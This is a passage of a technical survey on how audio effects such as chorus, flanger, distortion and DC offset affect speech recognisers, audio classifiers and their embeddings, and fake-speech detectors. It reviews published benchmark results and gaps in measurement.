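The gaps between systems are partly due to language. Whisper large-v3 matches Qwen3-ASR on clean English but makes four times as many errors on clean Mandarin. If half the clips are Mandarin, the error rate before any distortion would be almost 4% for Whisper and about 1.6% for Qwen3-ASR. The results for real distorted recordings are close to these estimates, so the real distortion may have added very few errors. On the simulated clips, error rates are above the estimates by about 5 percentage points for Whisper and 2 for Qwen3-ASR. The estimates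 are rough because the clips come from several collections.

Distortion was one of the milder conditions in the simulated part of the benchmark. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 8.8% with distortion, 18.2% with background noise and 39.9% with strong echo and reverberation. The echo condition adds copies of the sound delayed by 100 to 300 milliseconds, along with long reverberation, so it is far more severe than chorus. But it shows that this newer version of Whisper can still fail badly when delayed sound overlaps with speech.

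Xie and colleagues also built Mega-ASR by training Qwen3-ASR further on a large set of degraded speech that included electronic distortion. The extra training lowered the error rate in several conditions, for example from 19.4% to 14.2% on simulated phone playback recorded by another device, and from 4.2% to 2.6% on simulated connection dropouts. On distorted speech, the error rate rose slightly, from 3.4% to 3.7% on simulated clips and from 1.5% to 1.7% on real ones. The paper reports no confidence intervals, so these small increases could be due to chance. But the training and test clips imitate the same kinds of damage, so one would expect any benefit to show up here. Qwen3-ASR's error rate on distorted speech may already have been too low to improve much.

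The same study suggests that the ranking in *Speech Robust Bench* is out of date. In that benchmark, the first Canary did much worse than Whisper large-v2 on room effects. The newer Canary 1B v2 does about as well as Whisper large-v3 on VOiCES, a collection of speech played through loudspeakers in real rooms, often with background noise. Their average error rates are 11.7% and 11.8%. It is unknown whether the newer Canary also matches Whisper on chorus.

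Another benchmark, *TELEVAL* (2025), uses Chinese to test spoken language models, which hold conversations in speech. Its 11 acoustic conditions include severe dynamic-range clipping, reverberation, competing speakers and lost data packets. A conversational model can misunderstand a word and still give a suitable reply, so TELEVAL scores can't replace a word error rate.

### What nobody has measured

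No published study appears to measure a transcription system's errors under a flanger, a DC offset or cubic distortion that stays below its turning point. Chorus has been tested on older models, but there appear to be no published results for Whisper large-v3, Qwen3-ASR or the audio-language models that Xie and colleagues tested. A recent benchmark of speech effects by Zhang and colleagues tests identifying the effects in a recording and their strength, not transcribing the words.

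Using the public chorus files is the quickest way to fill part of this gap. LibriSpeech's test set has 2,620 recordings and about 52,000 words, so a rise of 0.5 percentage points in WER means about 260 extra errors at each level, enough to analyse by speaker and type of error. A flanger test would need new files, but they could be made from the same recordings, so the two effects could be compared directly.

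A new test should report the share of recordings with a WER above 30%, before and after the effect, as well as the average rise in WER. Xie and colleagues observed during training that most errors were confusions between single words as long as WER stayed below about 30%. Above that, the model began to drop whole sentences or invent them. If chorus adds five points to a model's WER, the model might have confused one extra word in 20 throughout the collection, or it might have transcribed 95% of the recordings as well as before and replaced the rest with fluent text that nobody spoke. The share above 30% would distinguish the two cases. A user can often spot and correct scattered mistakes, but invented sentences are hard to notice without listening to the audio.

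## Audio classifiers and their embeddings: controlled tests

Many audio classifier labels, such as "flute" or "siren", depend on timbre, the tone colour that comb filters and distortion change directly. Only one published experiment, from 2019, appears to compare chorus, flanger and distortion on the same classifier. In it, distortion did far more damage than chorus or flanger. Later work covers much larger models, but its only direct test of chorus and distortion uses emotion labels, and the effects may change which label is correct.

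### Instrument notes through studio plug-ins

Ramires and Serra tested a classifier that assigns each note to one of 11 instrument families, such as brass, guitar, organ or reed. They used NSynth, a collection of 305,979 single notes from 1,006 instruments. The training and test sets share no instruments, so memorising particular instruments doesn't help. The classifier is a small network with a single convolutional layer, and its input is the log-mel spectrogram of a four-second note.

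They processed the notes with free music-production plug-ins, using one plug-in per effect for the training notes and a different one for the test notes. For each effect they compared a network trained only on clean notes with one that also had processed copies in its training data:

| Effect | Plug-in for training | Plug-in for testing | Accuracy, clean training | Accuracy, with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
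| None | – | – | 73.8% | – |
| Flanger | TAL-Flanger | Blue Cat's Flanger | 70.5% | 70.0% |
| Chorus | TAL-Chorus-LX | Blue Cat's Chorus | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| Saturation | TAL-Tube | Ace | 48.4% | 46.1% |
| Echo | TAL-Dub-2 | ++delay | 47.2% | 43.2% |
| Reverberation | TAL-Reverb-4 | OrilRiver | 39.3% | 37.7% |
| Heavy distortion | TAL-Bitcrusher | CamelCrusher | 31.5% | 35.2% |

Flanger lowered the clean-trained network's accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, chorus by 10.3, saturation by 25.4 and heavy distortion by 42.3. Ramires and Serra wanted the saturation to be subtle, without noticeable distortion, but the network still misclassified more than half of the saturated notes.

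One likely reason is that a flute differs from a clarinet in large part by the relative strength of its harmonics. A nonlinear curve changes those strengths for as long as the note is loud. A flute note with few strong harmonics gains some and starts to resemble a reed or brass instrument. A flanger's notches, by contrast, keep moving, so each harmonic is strong at some moments and weak at others over four seconds. The classifier therefore still gets some nearly undisturbed frames. Ramires and Serra don't report which families the network confused, so this explanation is untested.

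A change of pitch alone probably doesn't explain the ten-point drop under chorus. In their pitch-shifting test, they detuned whole notes by 17 to 83 cents and accuracy only fell to 69.8%, while a typical chorus detunes its copy by less than that. A more likely cause is mixing the copy with the original, which makes the harmonics of a sustained note swell and fade. The spectrogram's frames are also 64 milliseconds long, more than twice Whisper's, so a sound and its copy 30 milliseconds later can interfere within the same frame.

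The ranking of effects depends on the presets used. Ramires and Serra left each plug-in at its factory default unless the default barely changed the sound. Designers choose presets to show off a plug-in, so the default flanger and the default amplifier aren't necessarily equally strong. A flanger with strong feedback might have reduced accuracy more than mild saturation. They also tested each effect at only one setting, so the results don't show whether accuracy declines gradually or collapses at some point.

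The saturation test probably also changed more than the harmonics. Ace imitates a 1950s valve amplifier, a type that also alters the balance of bass and treble. The heavy-distortion plug-in combines overdrive with a compressor. The study doesn't mention matching the loudness of processed and clean notes, so a change in level could account for some of the errors. Running the clean notes through a volume change and an equaliser set to the amplifier's tone would show how much of the 25 points came from the distortion itself.

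### Why augmentation helped so little

Augmentation raised accuracy by 0.9 points on chorus and lowered it by 0.4 on flanger. NSynth's test set has 4,096 notes, so these changes amount to 36 and 18 notes. On clean notes, the seven augmented networks (one for each effect above and one for pitch shifting) scored between 73.3% and 74.7%, so differences of about a point are common between networks that differ only in augmentation. Neither change is evidence that training on the effect helped or hurt.

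Augmentation brought a sizeable gain only for heavy distortion, the effect whose two plug-ins have the least in common. TAL-Bitcrusher lowers the sampling rate and the number of bits per sample, while CamelCrusher imitates an overdriven valve. Training on one kind of damage may have made the network rely less on fine spectral detail in general. If so, accuracy on saturation should also have risen, but it fell by 2.3 points.

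Ramires and Serra suggest that the results may be poor because the network is too small to learn from the extra data, or because the training plug-ins sound too different from the test plug-ins. They could have separated these explanations by also testing on notes processed with the training plug-ins. High accuracy on those notes would mean that the network had learned only one manufacturer's version of the effect, while low accuracy would point to the network's size or training.

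Results for background noise suggest that a change of material between training and testing needn't ruin augmentation. Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, trained 40 networks of different designs and sizes to recognise spoken commands such as "yes" and "left". They added vehicle noise and gunshots to the training recordings, then tested with three kinds of noise. These are the error rates of the best networks that use mel spectrograms:

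| Test recordings | Trained on clean speech | Trained on noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Noise used in training | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| New noise of the same kinds | 15.0% | 5.5% |
| Noise from another collection | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Clean speech from another collection | 2.8% | 5.4% |

Most of the benefit carried over to unfamiliar noise. However, the last row shows that noise training nearly doubled the error rate on commands from Common Voice, whose speakers and recording conditions differ from those in the training data. Anyone who augments training data with chorus should therefore test on clean recordings from another collection as well as on chorused ones.

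Larger networks may also gain more from augmentation with effects. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their effect detector on degraded speech, which improved its detection in every test condition, including on speech from a collection not used in training. Their model is meant to detect effects rather than be robust to them, so this result supports the role of network size but does not replicate the NSynth test.

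### Emotion labels from frozen models

Since 2019, developers have increasingly built classifiers on large pretrained models. They keep the large model's weights fixed, or "frozen", and train only a small classifier on its embeddings. If an effect shifts the embeddings, it changes the input to every classifier built on that model.

*Exploring How Audio Effects Alter Emotion with Foundation Models* (Katsis, Lyberatos and colleagues, 2025) tested this design with three models. MERT was trained on 160,000 hours of music, CLAP on recordings paired with written descriptions, and Qwen2-Audio on more than 300,000 hours of speech, music and other sounds. The small classifiers on top were sets of decision trees. The researchers applied six effects from Spotify's Pedalboard, including chorus and distortion but not flanger, each at ten strengths.

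One of their collections, EMOPIA, has 1,087 clips of pop piano music labelled as excitement, anger, sadness or calmness. Another, witheFlow, has 235 recordings of solo instruments, and each can carry several emotion labels. The table gives the change in F1 from the weakest setting to the strongest:

| Effect | EMOPIA: Qwen2-Audio | EMOPIA: MERT | EMOPIA: CLAP | witheFlow: Qwen2-Audio | witheFlow: MERT | witheFlow: CLAP |
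|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chorus | −0.31 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Distortion | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.35 | −0.49 | −0.43 | −0.15 |
| Delay | −0.20 | −0.09 | +0.10 | −0.09 | −0.15 | 0.00 |

Distortion lowered F1 more than chorus did in all six comparisons, as it did in the NSynth experiment. The effect of chorus depended much more on the model. On EMOPIA, chorus lowered F1 nearly as much as distortion did for Qwen2-Audio, but only a fifth as much for CLAP.

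These figures compare the strongest setting with the weakest, not with clean music, so they leave out any damage the weakest setting had already done. A low starting score also limits how much a classifier can lose. Guessing among four equally common emotions gives an F1 of about 0.25, so a classifier that starts at 0.65 can lose about 0.4 before it is no better than guessing, while one that starts at 0.35 can lose only about 0.1 and would appear robust. CLAP's small losses on witheFlow may therefore reflect a low starting score.

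The chorus scale used by Katsis and colleagues also combines changes in modulation speed, modulation depth and feedback. If they left the average delay at Pedalboard's default of 7 milliseconds, their chorus produces a moving comb filter with notches about 140 Hz apart, which is much closer to a flanger than to the chorus in *Speech Robust Bench*. In that case, a result for one of these choruses is weak evidence about the other.

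The main complication with distortion is loudness. Unless the output is turned back down, a gain of 20 dB before Pedalboard's tanh curve raises a soft piano tone from an amplitude of 0.05 to about 0.46. Loud music tends to sound more excited or angry than quiet music, so the volume and flattened dynamics could change a classifier's output even if the new harmonics had no effect. The two volume controls proposed earlier would show how much of the fall in F1 comes from loudness alone.

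### Stable plots, falling scores

Katsis and colleagues also plotted how the embeddings moved as each effect got stronger. They chose the 25 features most useful for telling the emotions apart and reduced them to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. For EMOPIA, they used five clips per emotion. CLAP's points moved far, especially under delay, chorus and distortion, while MERT's moved comparatively little. They conclude that MERT is relatively robust, probably because it was trained on music.

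MERT's F1 on EMOPIA nevertheless fell by 0.39 under distortion, so stable embeddings don't guarantee stable predictions. This was the largest drop of the three models, but the other two lost almost as much, so it doesn't make MERT the most fragile. CLAP showed the opposite mismatch under delay, where its embeddings moved far but its F1 rose by 0.10.

The method could produce this mismatch in several ways. MERT describes each moment of music with 1,024 numbers, so the decision trees may have used some that the plot left out. UMAP also doesn't preserve distances reliably, so a short path in the plot can correspond to a large change in the embedding. Even a small change can alter the predicted label if it crosses a decision boundary. Suppose a tree labels a clip angry whenever a certain feature exceeds 0.50. If most calm clips have values around 0.45, an increase of 0.1 makes the tree label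 them angry, while a shift of 0.4 in a feature the tree never uses has no effect.

*A Study on Robustness to Perturbations for Representations of Environmental Sound* (2022) had already found a related problem with city sounds. The study simulated the effects of different microphones and acoustic conditions, then measured how far the embeddings of YAMNet and OpenL3 moved. It used three distance measures because each captured only one aspect of the change and could mislead on its own. It also measured how well classifiers worked on the altered embeddings, which is the only direct test of whether an effect causes errors.

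Plots of whole effect chains have the same limits. Katsis and colleagues imitated the guitar sounds of Pink Floyd, U2 and Rage Against the Machine. The Rage Against the Machine chain, which combined heavy distortion with moderate chorus, moved the embeddings of different recordings in nearly the same direction. The researchers suggest that artists choose combinations that evoke stronger emotions, but any strong processing would also produce a large, consistent shift, whatever its emotional effect.

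### Whether a distorted piano is still calm

A drop in F1 counts as a loss of robustness only if the original label is still correct for the altered audio, and there is good reason to doubt that for music emotion. Strong distortion consistently made the classifiers label more clips angry and fewer calm. A listener might well do the same after hearing a gentle piano piece through an overdriven amplifier.

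Katsis and colleagues set out to study how effects alter emotion, and they treat a falling score as a sign that the effect and the emotion may be connected. They also discuss robustness, but the same drop can't be evidence for both without new ratings from listeners, which they leave to future work.

Listening research shows that the concern is real for at least reverberation. In a study that Katsis and colleagues cite, listeners rated recorded music with longer reverberation as more sublime, a group of emotions that includes awe and nostalgia. The labels in witheFlow come from a scale that includes nostalgia and wonder, so a classifier that adds nostalgia or wonder after reverberation is applied could be right.

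A test with listeners could separate model errors from cases where the effect changed the correct label. Suppose a collection has 100 calm clips, and after distortion a classifier labels 60 of them angry. The published method counts 60 errors. If listeners who have not heard the originals also call 45 of those 60 clips angry, the classifier made only 15 errors on the 60. Any clip that the listeners call angry but the classifier still labels calm would be another error. Listeners should rate the clean clips too, because people often disagree about emotion in music even without an effect.

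The doubt is smaller for chorus but remains. Stronger chorus tended to increase calm labels from the CLAP and MERT classifiers, and a soft, shimmering piano may indeed sound calmer. A guitar played through a distortion unit is still a guitar, so the NSynth instrument results are better evidence about robustness than the emotion results, even though they come from an older, smaller network.

### A direction that tracks the effect

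If an effect always moved embeddings in the same direction, developers could remove that direction and make every classifier that uses the embeddings more robust without retraining the large embedding model. In *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pre-trained Audio Embeddings to Common Effects*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a direction in OpenL3, CLAP and PANNs (a family of networks trained to label everyday sounds). They tested gain (volume), low-pass filtering, reverberation and bitcrushing, so their results apply to chorus and harmonic distortion only by analogy.

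They used 6,705 three-second excerpts from IRMAS, a music collection with 11 instrument classes, and processed them at many strengths. For each instrument they then applied canonical correlation analysis. If $x$ is an embedding and $r$ is the rank of the effect's strength (1 for the weakest setting, 2 for the next and so on), the method finds the direction $u$ that maximises

$$\operatorname{corr}(u^\top x,\;r).$$

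The product $u^\top x$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. If it rises steadily with the strength of the effect in all recordings, $u$ is a direction that tracks the effect. Deng and colleagues report the squared rank correlation, where 1 means that the weighted sum puts all the settings in the right order. The averages over instruments are:

| Model | Low-pass filter | Reverberation | Bitcrushing | Gain |
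|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenL3 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| PANNs | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| CLAP | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Some of this correlation comes from the number of adjustable weights. A PANNs embedding has 2,048 numbers, and IRMAS has about 610 excerpts per instrument, so twelve bit depths would give around 7,300 points for each instrument. If the same points are used for fitting and scoring, fitting 2,048 weights to them gives a squared correlation of about 0.28 even when the data contain no relationship. This effect is far too small to explain the values near 1, but it makes the 0.70 for bitcrushing less impressive than it appears.

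When Deng and colleagues analysed each recording separately, the value was exactly 1 in every case. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a space of 512 or more dimensions there is nearly always a direction that puts a dozen points in any chosen order. These directions differed greatly from one recording to another, which is more informative.

To remove a direction $u$ of length 1, they subtracted the part of the embedding that lies along it:

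$$x'=x-(u^\top x)\,u.$$

They then trained a simple classifier to recognise each instrument in clean recordings and tested it on processed ones, and vice versa. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen recording of the instrument higher than one of another instrument. Removing the direction found by canonical correlation analysis usually made almost no difference. Removing the average movement of the embeddings often raised the AUC by 0.003 to 0.01, but sometimes lowered it by as much. Stronger audio effects still reduced the AUC more.

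A direction in embedding space can track an effect perfectly and still be useless for removing it. Suppose an effect moves the two-dimensional embedding of one cello recording by (1, 1) and that of another by (1, −1). The first number increases by 1 in both cases, so it tracks the effect without error. Deleting it leaves the second number shifted up by 1 for one recording and down by 1 for the other, and a classifier that uses the second number still makes the same mistakes.

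Yonay, Hammond and Yang (2026), in *Masked Contrastive Pre-Training Improves Music Audio Key Detection*, seem to find the opposite. They trained linear models to predict how an alteration changes the embeddings of Myna-Vertical, a music model, and report accurate predictions for most of the alterations they tried. A linear model can move different recordings in different directions, so this result doesn't establish that each alteration has its own direction, as they conclude. For example, if the two cello recordings start at (0, 1) and (0, −1), a linear model that adds 1 to the first number and doubles the second reproduces both movements exactly. The two studies can therefore both be right, and a learned linear correction might succeed where removing one direction fails. Yonay and colleagues give no accuracy for individual effects and don't name chorus or harmonic distortion among the alterations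 they tried.

Of the effects Deng and colleagues tested, reverberation is the closest to chorus, because both add delayed copies of the signal. Bitcrushing is a poorer substitute for cubic distortion. It rounds each sample to one of a few levels, so it does proportionally more damage to quiet sounds, while cubic distortion mainly affects loud ones. The gain result applies more directly, because changing only the volume moved the embeddings of all three models in a trackable way. A distortion test that doesn't match loudness will therefore measure that movement too.

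An embedding that retains traces of an effect can also be useful. *PEACE* (2026) matches processed audio with the code for the effect that produced it. It matched time-based effects such as reverberation and delay best, and it suggests that distortion would be easier to match with an encoder that works on the waveform instead of a log-mel spectrogram. Distortion was harder to match but harmed the emotion classifiers most, so how easily an effect can be identified in an embedding is a poor guide to how many errors it causes.

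### Sound events, keywords and speakers

No published test appears to apply chorus, flanger, harmonic distortion or DC offset to a current classifier of everyday sounds, spoken keywords or speakers. The most similar recent experiments use filters, noise, room reflections and clipping.

*Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, 2026 conference paper) tests the perturbation closest to a flanger's comb filter. The researchers multiplied each mel band of a spectrogram by a fixed factor between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. An adversarial search chose the factors separately for each recording to make the classifier fail. They tested two networks, PaSST and CNN14, on 50 classes of everyday sounds, 35 spoken commands and the NSynth notes.

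Accuracy dropped sharply on all three tasks, even for small $\varepsilon$. The everyday sounds were the most vulnerable, possibly because that collection has only 1,200 training recordings. The attack controls just 128 numbers for PaSST and 64 for CNN14. The networks' training had included several kinds of augmentation, among them random volume changes.

A weak, static comb filter falls within this range. Adding a delayed copy at 10% strength multiplies amplitudes by factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Such a comb isn't chosen to defeat a particular classifier, so it should do much less damage on average than the attack. Dettmer and colleagues also tried random filters, which caused significantly fewer errors than the attack in five of the six combinations of network and task. The random search is still a harsher test than a single comb, because it can try many filters on each recording until one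 works. A flanger also moves its notches during the recording, which none of these filters do.

Training on the attacks made PaSST much more robust on all three tasks, but it slightly reduced accuracy on clean recordings and took up to ten times as long. This result is more encouraging than the 2019 augmentation result, which used some of the same notes. But the training and test filters came from the same method, so this result doesn't show whether the benefit would extend to a comb filter or a new plug-in.

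*SVeritas* (Baali, Bisht and colleagues, 2025) tested six speaker verification models, which check whether two recordings come from the same person, under noise, room reflections, phone codecs and attacks. With everyday noise 15 dB below the speech, adding room reflections raised the equal error rate from 10.5% to 19.4% for RedimNet and from 13.6% to 15.9% for ECAPA-TDNN. Delayed copies of the speech can therefore make speakers harder to recognise, but real rooms produce thousands of copies over a much longer time than a chorus effect does. The codec results are doubtful because the error rates for three different codecs are identical to two decimal places in every condition.

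The closest evidence on distortion comes from *Cochleagram-based Noise Adapted Speaker Identification System for Distorted Speech* (2025). At what seems to be the strongest level of peak clipping tested, four versions of the system identified between 79% and 95% of speakers in one collection. All the percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 39, so the best and worst versions probably differ by only six test items. The paper gives its clipping thresholds in milliseconds, which isn't a unit of amplitude, so the severity of the clipping is unclear.

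Speaker verification compares two recordings, so researchers designing a new test would have to choose whether to apply chorus to one or both. Applying it to only one makes recordings of the same person less alike, and the model may reject the right speaker. If both are processed, the shared effect may make different people sound more alike, and the model may accept the wrong one. A study should report the two conditions separately because they test different failures.

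For everyday sounds, the tester has to check the labels again. A dog's bark still sounds like a bark under mild distortion, but heavy clipping can turn rain and sea waves into much the same hiss. Even at moderate strength, a flanger can make wind sound a lot like a passing jet, and the 50-class collection that Dettmer and colleagues used includes both wind and aeroplanes. If a classifier labels the altered wind "aeroplane", listeners may well choose the same label.

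## Fake-speech detectors and watermarks: tests and training with distortion

A fake-speech detector may have to rely mostly on the fine detail in a recording, because good synthetic speech has convincing words, voice and accent. A transcription system can get the words right without much of that detail.

The remaining clues can be very faint. Suppose a speech synthesiser leaves unwanted components 50 dB below the voice. A cubic with a THD of 2.2%, the second level of the scale proposed earlier, adds a third harmonic 33 dB below the original tone. The distortion is 17 dB stronger than the clue. If they share a frequency band, the distortion can mask the clue in a fake recording or produce a similar sound in a genuine one.

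Some clues that a recording is fake have nothing to do with speech synthesis. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeePen* that in some datasets the length of the silences accurately predicts which recordings are fake. Chorus and overdrive both make pauses louder, so either could change the output of a detector that relies on silence.

No published test appears to apply chorus, flanger, cubic distortion or DC offset to a fake-speech detector. The closest evidence comes from detectors trained on a related kind of distortion and from tests with echo and coarse rounding.

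### The distortion in RawBoost

Tak, Kamble and colleagues (2021), in *RawBoost*, introduced an augmentation method that new detectors still use. It imitates the damage that telephone lines, microphones and amplifiers do to speech, and it needs no recordings of real noise. Its distortion step computes

$$y[n]=\sum_{j=1}^{5} g_j\sum_{i} b_{ij}\,x^{j}[n-i],$$

where $x$ is the waveform, $g_j$ a gain and $b_{ij}$ the coefficients of a filter. For $j=1$ this is ordinary filtering. For $j=2$ to $5$, the software first raises every sample to the power $j$ and then filters the result with a different filter. Engineers call a fixed curve followed by a filter a Hammerstein system.

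Each filter has five notches at random frequencies between 20 and 8,000 Hz. The filtered waveform keeps its full strength, while the higher powers of the waveform are 5 to 20 dB weaker. The $j=1$ term is a little like a flanger with a fixed delay, except that its notches are unevenly spaced.

The even powers create a DC component. For a tone $x=A\cos\theta$,

$$x^2=\frac{A^2}{2}+\frac{A^2}{2}\cos2\theta,\qquad x^4=\frac{3A^4}{8}+\frac{A^4}{2}\cos2\theta+\frac{A^4}{8}\cos4\theta.$$

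The constants appear because an even power is never negative, so its average is above zero for any sound except silence. Odd powers keep the sign of each sample, so the positive and negative halves of a tone cancel.

The average of $x^2$ is the square of the RMS level, so for speech at an RMS of 0.05 it is 0.0025. But during a loud tone of amplitude 0.5, the two even powers together contribute 0.148, or 0.083 after a 5 dB reduction. This is close to the top level of the DC-offset scale proposed earlier. As with half-wave rectification, subtracting the file's mean doesn't fully remove this offset. The filters also affect how much of it reaches the output, since a notch near 20 Hz can weaken a constant too.

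If RawBoost's filters pass everything unchanged, a tone of amplitude 0.5 gets a THD of between 3% and 16%, mostly from the second harmonic, which the cubic doesn't produce. RawBoost also adds the cube where the cubic subtracts it, so it exaggerates loud peaks instead of flattening them. Because the formula works at the original sampling rate, the fifth harmonic of any tone above 1,600 Hz aliases in 16 kHz audio. RawBoost therefore doesn't train a detector on the kind of distortion an overloaded amplifier typically adds.

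RawBoost can also add two kinds of noise. Impulsive noise changes up to 10% of the samples, chosen at random, by a random multiple of their own value, so the clicks are loudest where the speech is loudest. Coloured noise is a steady hiss with a random spectrum, 10 to 40 dB below the speech.

### What the distortion contributed

Tak and colleagues tested RawBoost on the telephone part of ASVspoof 2021, a public challenge for fake-speech detectors. The training recordings came from the 2019 challenge and had never passed through a telephone network, while nearly all the test recordings had. The detector was RawNet2, a neural network that takes the waveform as input.

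| Augmentation during training | EER |
|---|---|
| None | 9.50% |
| Filtered powers | 7.22% |
| Impulsive noise | 6.09% |
| Coloured noise | 7.85% |
| Filtered powers, then impulsive noise | 5.31% |
| Filtered powers, then coloured noise | 6.27% |
| Impulsive noise, then coloured noise | 6.58% |
| All three in sequence | 5.39% |

Every version of RawBoost helped, but impulsive noise alone helped more than the filtered powers alone. When training already included impulsive noise, adding the filtered powers lowered the EER by only another 0.78 percentage points.

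Even that improvement may not come from harmonic distortion. The filtered powers include the ordinary filtering at $j=1$, and a telephone line is largely a filter. The published table does not include a run with filtering alone, although this would only require stopping the sum at $j=1$. Comparing that run with the full sum, over several training runs each, would show what the nonlinear part adds. Another run with only the odd powers would show whether the even harmonics and the DC component matter.

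Several training runs are necessary because neural networks start from random weights, so the results can vary a lot. In *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0*, Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022) trained each detector three times. Without augmentation, their main detector had an EER of 4.48% in its best run but 6.15% on average. That difference is about twice the 0.78 points in the earlier study, although the two studies used different networks.

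The 2022 study compared a detector built on a large version of wav2vec 2.0, which had already learned from speech in 128 languages, with one that starts from a simple bank of filters. It used the telephone recordings again and added a second collection, whose recordings had gone through audio compression and came from more varied sources. These are the average EERs over three runs:

| Test recordings | Augmentation | Filter bank | wav2vec 2.0 |
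|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | none | 11.6% | 6.2% |
| Telephone | filtered powers and impulsive noise | 7.9% | 1.0% |
| Compressed | none | 25.1% | 7.7% |
| Compressed | coloured noise | 25.4% | 3.7% |
| Compressed | filtered powers and impulsive noise | 20.5% | 7.3% |

Training with the combination that included distortion worked very well for telephone speech. On compressed speech, it hardly helped the wav2vec 2.0 detector, while plain coloured noise halved that detector's errors. For the filter-bank detector, only the combination with distortion helped. The value of distortion in training therefore depends on the network and on the damage in the test recordings.

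### RawBoost in recent detectors

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative recent comparison in *Teffic-Audio*. Their detector has the lowest overall EER among the public systems on Speech-DF-Arena, a leaderboard that combines 14 test collections. They trained it without augmentation, with RawBoost alone, and with a mixture of eight augmentations: RawBoost, room reflections, background noise, small pitch shifts, filters, short dropouts, audio compression and lost data packets.

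| Augmentation | All 14 collections | ASVspoof 2021, telephone | ASVspoof 2021, compressed | ASVspoof 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 8.0% | 1.3% | 13.6% |
| RawBoost only | 5.9% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 17.8% |
| Mixture of eight | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

RawBoost alone reduced errors on both 2021 collections, including the telephone recordings it was designed for, but increased them on the 2024 collection and slightly raised the overall EER. Lin and colleagues calculate the overall EER with a single threshold for all 14 collections, which is closer to how a detector works in use than a new threshold for each. The mixture did far better, but the study doesn't report a version without RawBoost, so RawBoost's share of the improvement is unknown. Compression and packet loss are at least as likely to explain it, since the largest improvements were on recordings with compression or transmission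 damage.

Other results are also mixed. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) compared five augmentation setups on the same training data, and RawBoost alone had the lowest average EER. *Component-Level Ensemble Fusion for Speech and Environmental Sound Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that training with filtered powers of the signal and impulsive noise helped some networks but not others, so the developers kept versions trained with and without them.

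A detector trained with RawBoost also hasn't necessarily been trained on distortion. The public code has numbered settings, which *Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) lists. Setting 3 adds only coloured noise, setting 5 combines the filtered powers with impulsive noise, and setting 4 uses all three. That study used setting 3 when training on several collections at once, so RawBoost added no harmonics to those recordings. *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5* (2026) describes RawBoost's distortion step as a short random filter and doesn't mention powers. Readers need the setting number, and preferably the code, to tell whether a detector was trained on distortion.

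Attackers can also use effects to tamper with training data. Koffas and colleagues showed that ordinary music effects can serve as hidden triggers, so that a model trained on the tampered data gives wrong answers when the effect is present.

### Detectors under echo and coarse rounding

Li, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, built AudioPerturber, a tool with 18 kinds of alteration. The version of the study published in June 2026 tests ten detectors. Of the tool's alterations, echo is the most similar to chorus, and quantisation, the rounding used in bitcrushing, is the most similar to waveshaping.

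The echoes arrive 0.1 to 0.9 seconds late. The shortest delay equals the longest in the *Speech Robust Bench* chorus, but each echo's delay is constant. Even the 0.1-second echo lowered the accuracy of the wav2vec 2.0 detector from 98.7% to 55.8%, little better than guessing. HuBERT fell from 99.3% to 82.3% and Whisper from 99.4% to about 90%. Several others lost little accuracy, including the detector built on Wave2Vec2BERT, a newer relative of wav2vec 2.0. An algorithm that estimates perceived quality from 1 to 5 scored all the echoes above 4, so they were mild by that measure.

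Li and colleagues suggest that detectors based on frequency features resist echo better than those that depend on timing, but their results only partly fit this. AASIST was among the more robust detectors although it takes the raw waveform, as wav2vec 2.0 does, and Whisper lost about nine points despite taking a log-mel spectrogram.

For almost every detector, clean accuracy is exactly 100% minus the EER, which suggests that the study chose a new threshold for each set of recordings. If so, the echo made genuine and fake speech harder to tell apart, and the accuracy figures leave out any further errors a detector would make by keeping its old threshold.

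Quantisation ranged from 2 to 10 bits per sample, and detection got much worse at 2, 4 and 6 bits. At 6 bits, the rounding error can reach 1.6% of full scale, enough to erase a quiet breath or turn it into a buzz. This suggests that these detectors depend on quiet detail. Cubic distortion leaves that detail almost untouched, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detectors would handle it.

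All the fake recordings in this study imitate a single speaker, and the researchers trained every detector on the same collection. Such detectors may learn narrower clues than one trained on many collections, such as Teffic-Audio. In this study too, fine-tuning on altered recordings helped: pitch shifts, time stretching and two kinds of compression made the Wave2Vec2BERT detector more accurate overall on altered recordings.

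False alarms are a particular concern for people who process their own voices. Müller and colleagues scored genuine and fake recordings separately, and found that adding echo or reducing recordings to 8 bits could make detectors reject genuine speech. The 2022 wav2vec 2.0 system, trained with RawBoost, recognised 100% of the genuine recordings before echo was added and 46% afterwards. RawBoost's filters have at most 100 coefficients, which cover about 6 milliseconds at 16 kHz, so the training never included a copy of the signal delayed by a tenth of a second.

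If one genuine recording in 50 had an echo like this, the detector would wrongly flag about 1% of all genuine speech because of the echo alone. Chorus might cause fewer false alarms because its copies arrive sooner and are often weaker, but nobody has measured this. A chorus test should keep the threshold set on clean speech and report the false-alarm rate separately.

### Watermarks under clipping and echo

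A watermark is a hidden mark that the maker of an audio generator adds to its output so that software can later identify the recording as generated. A fake-speech detector has to find whatever traces a synthesiser leaves, but the designer of a watermark chooses the trace and can train it to survive particular kinds of damage.

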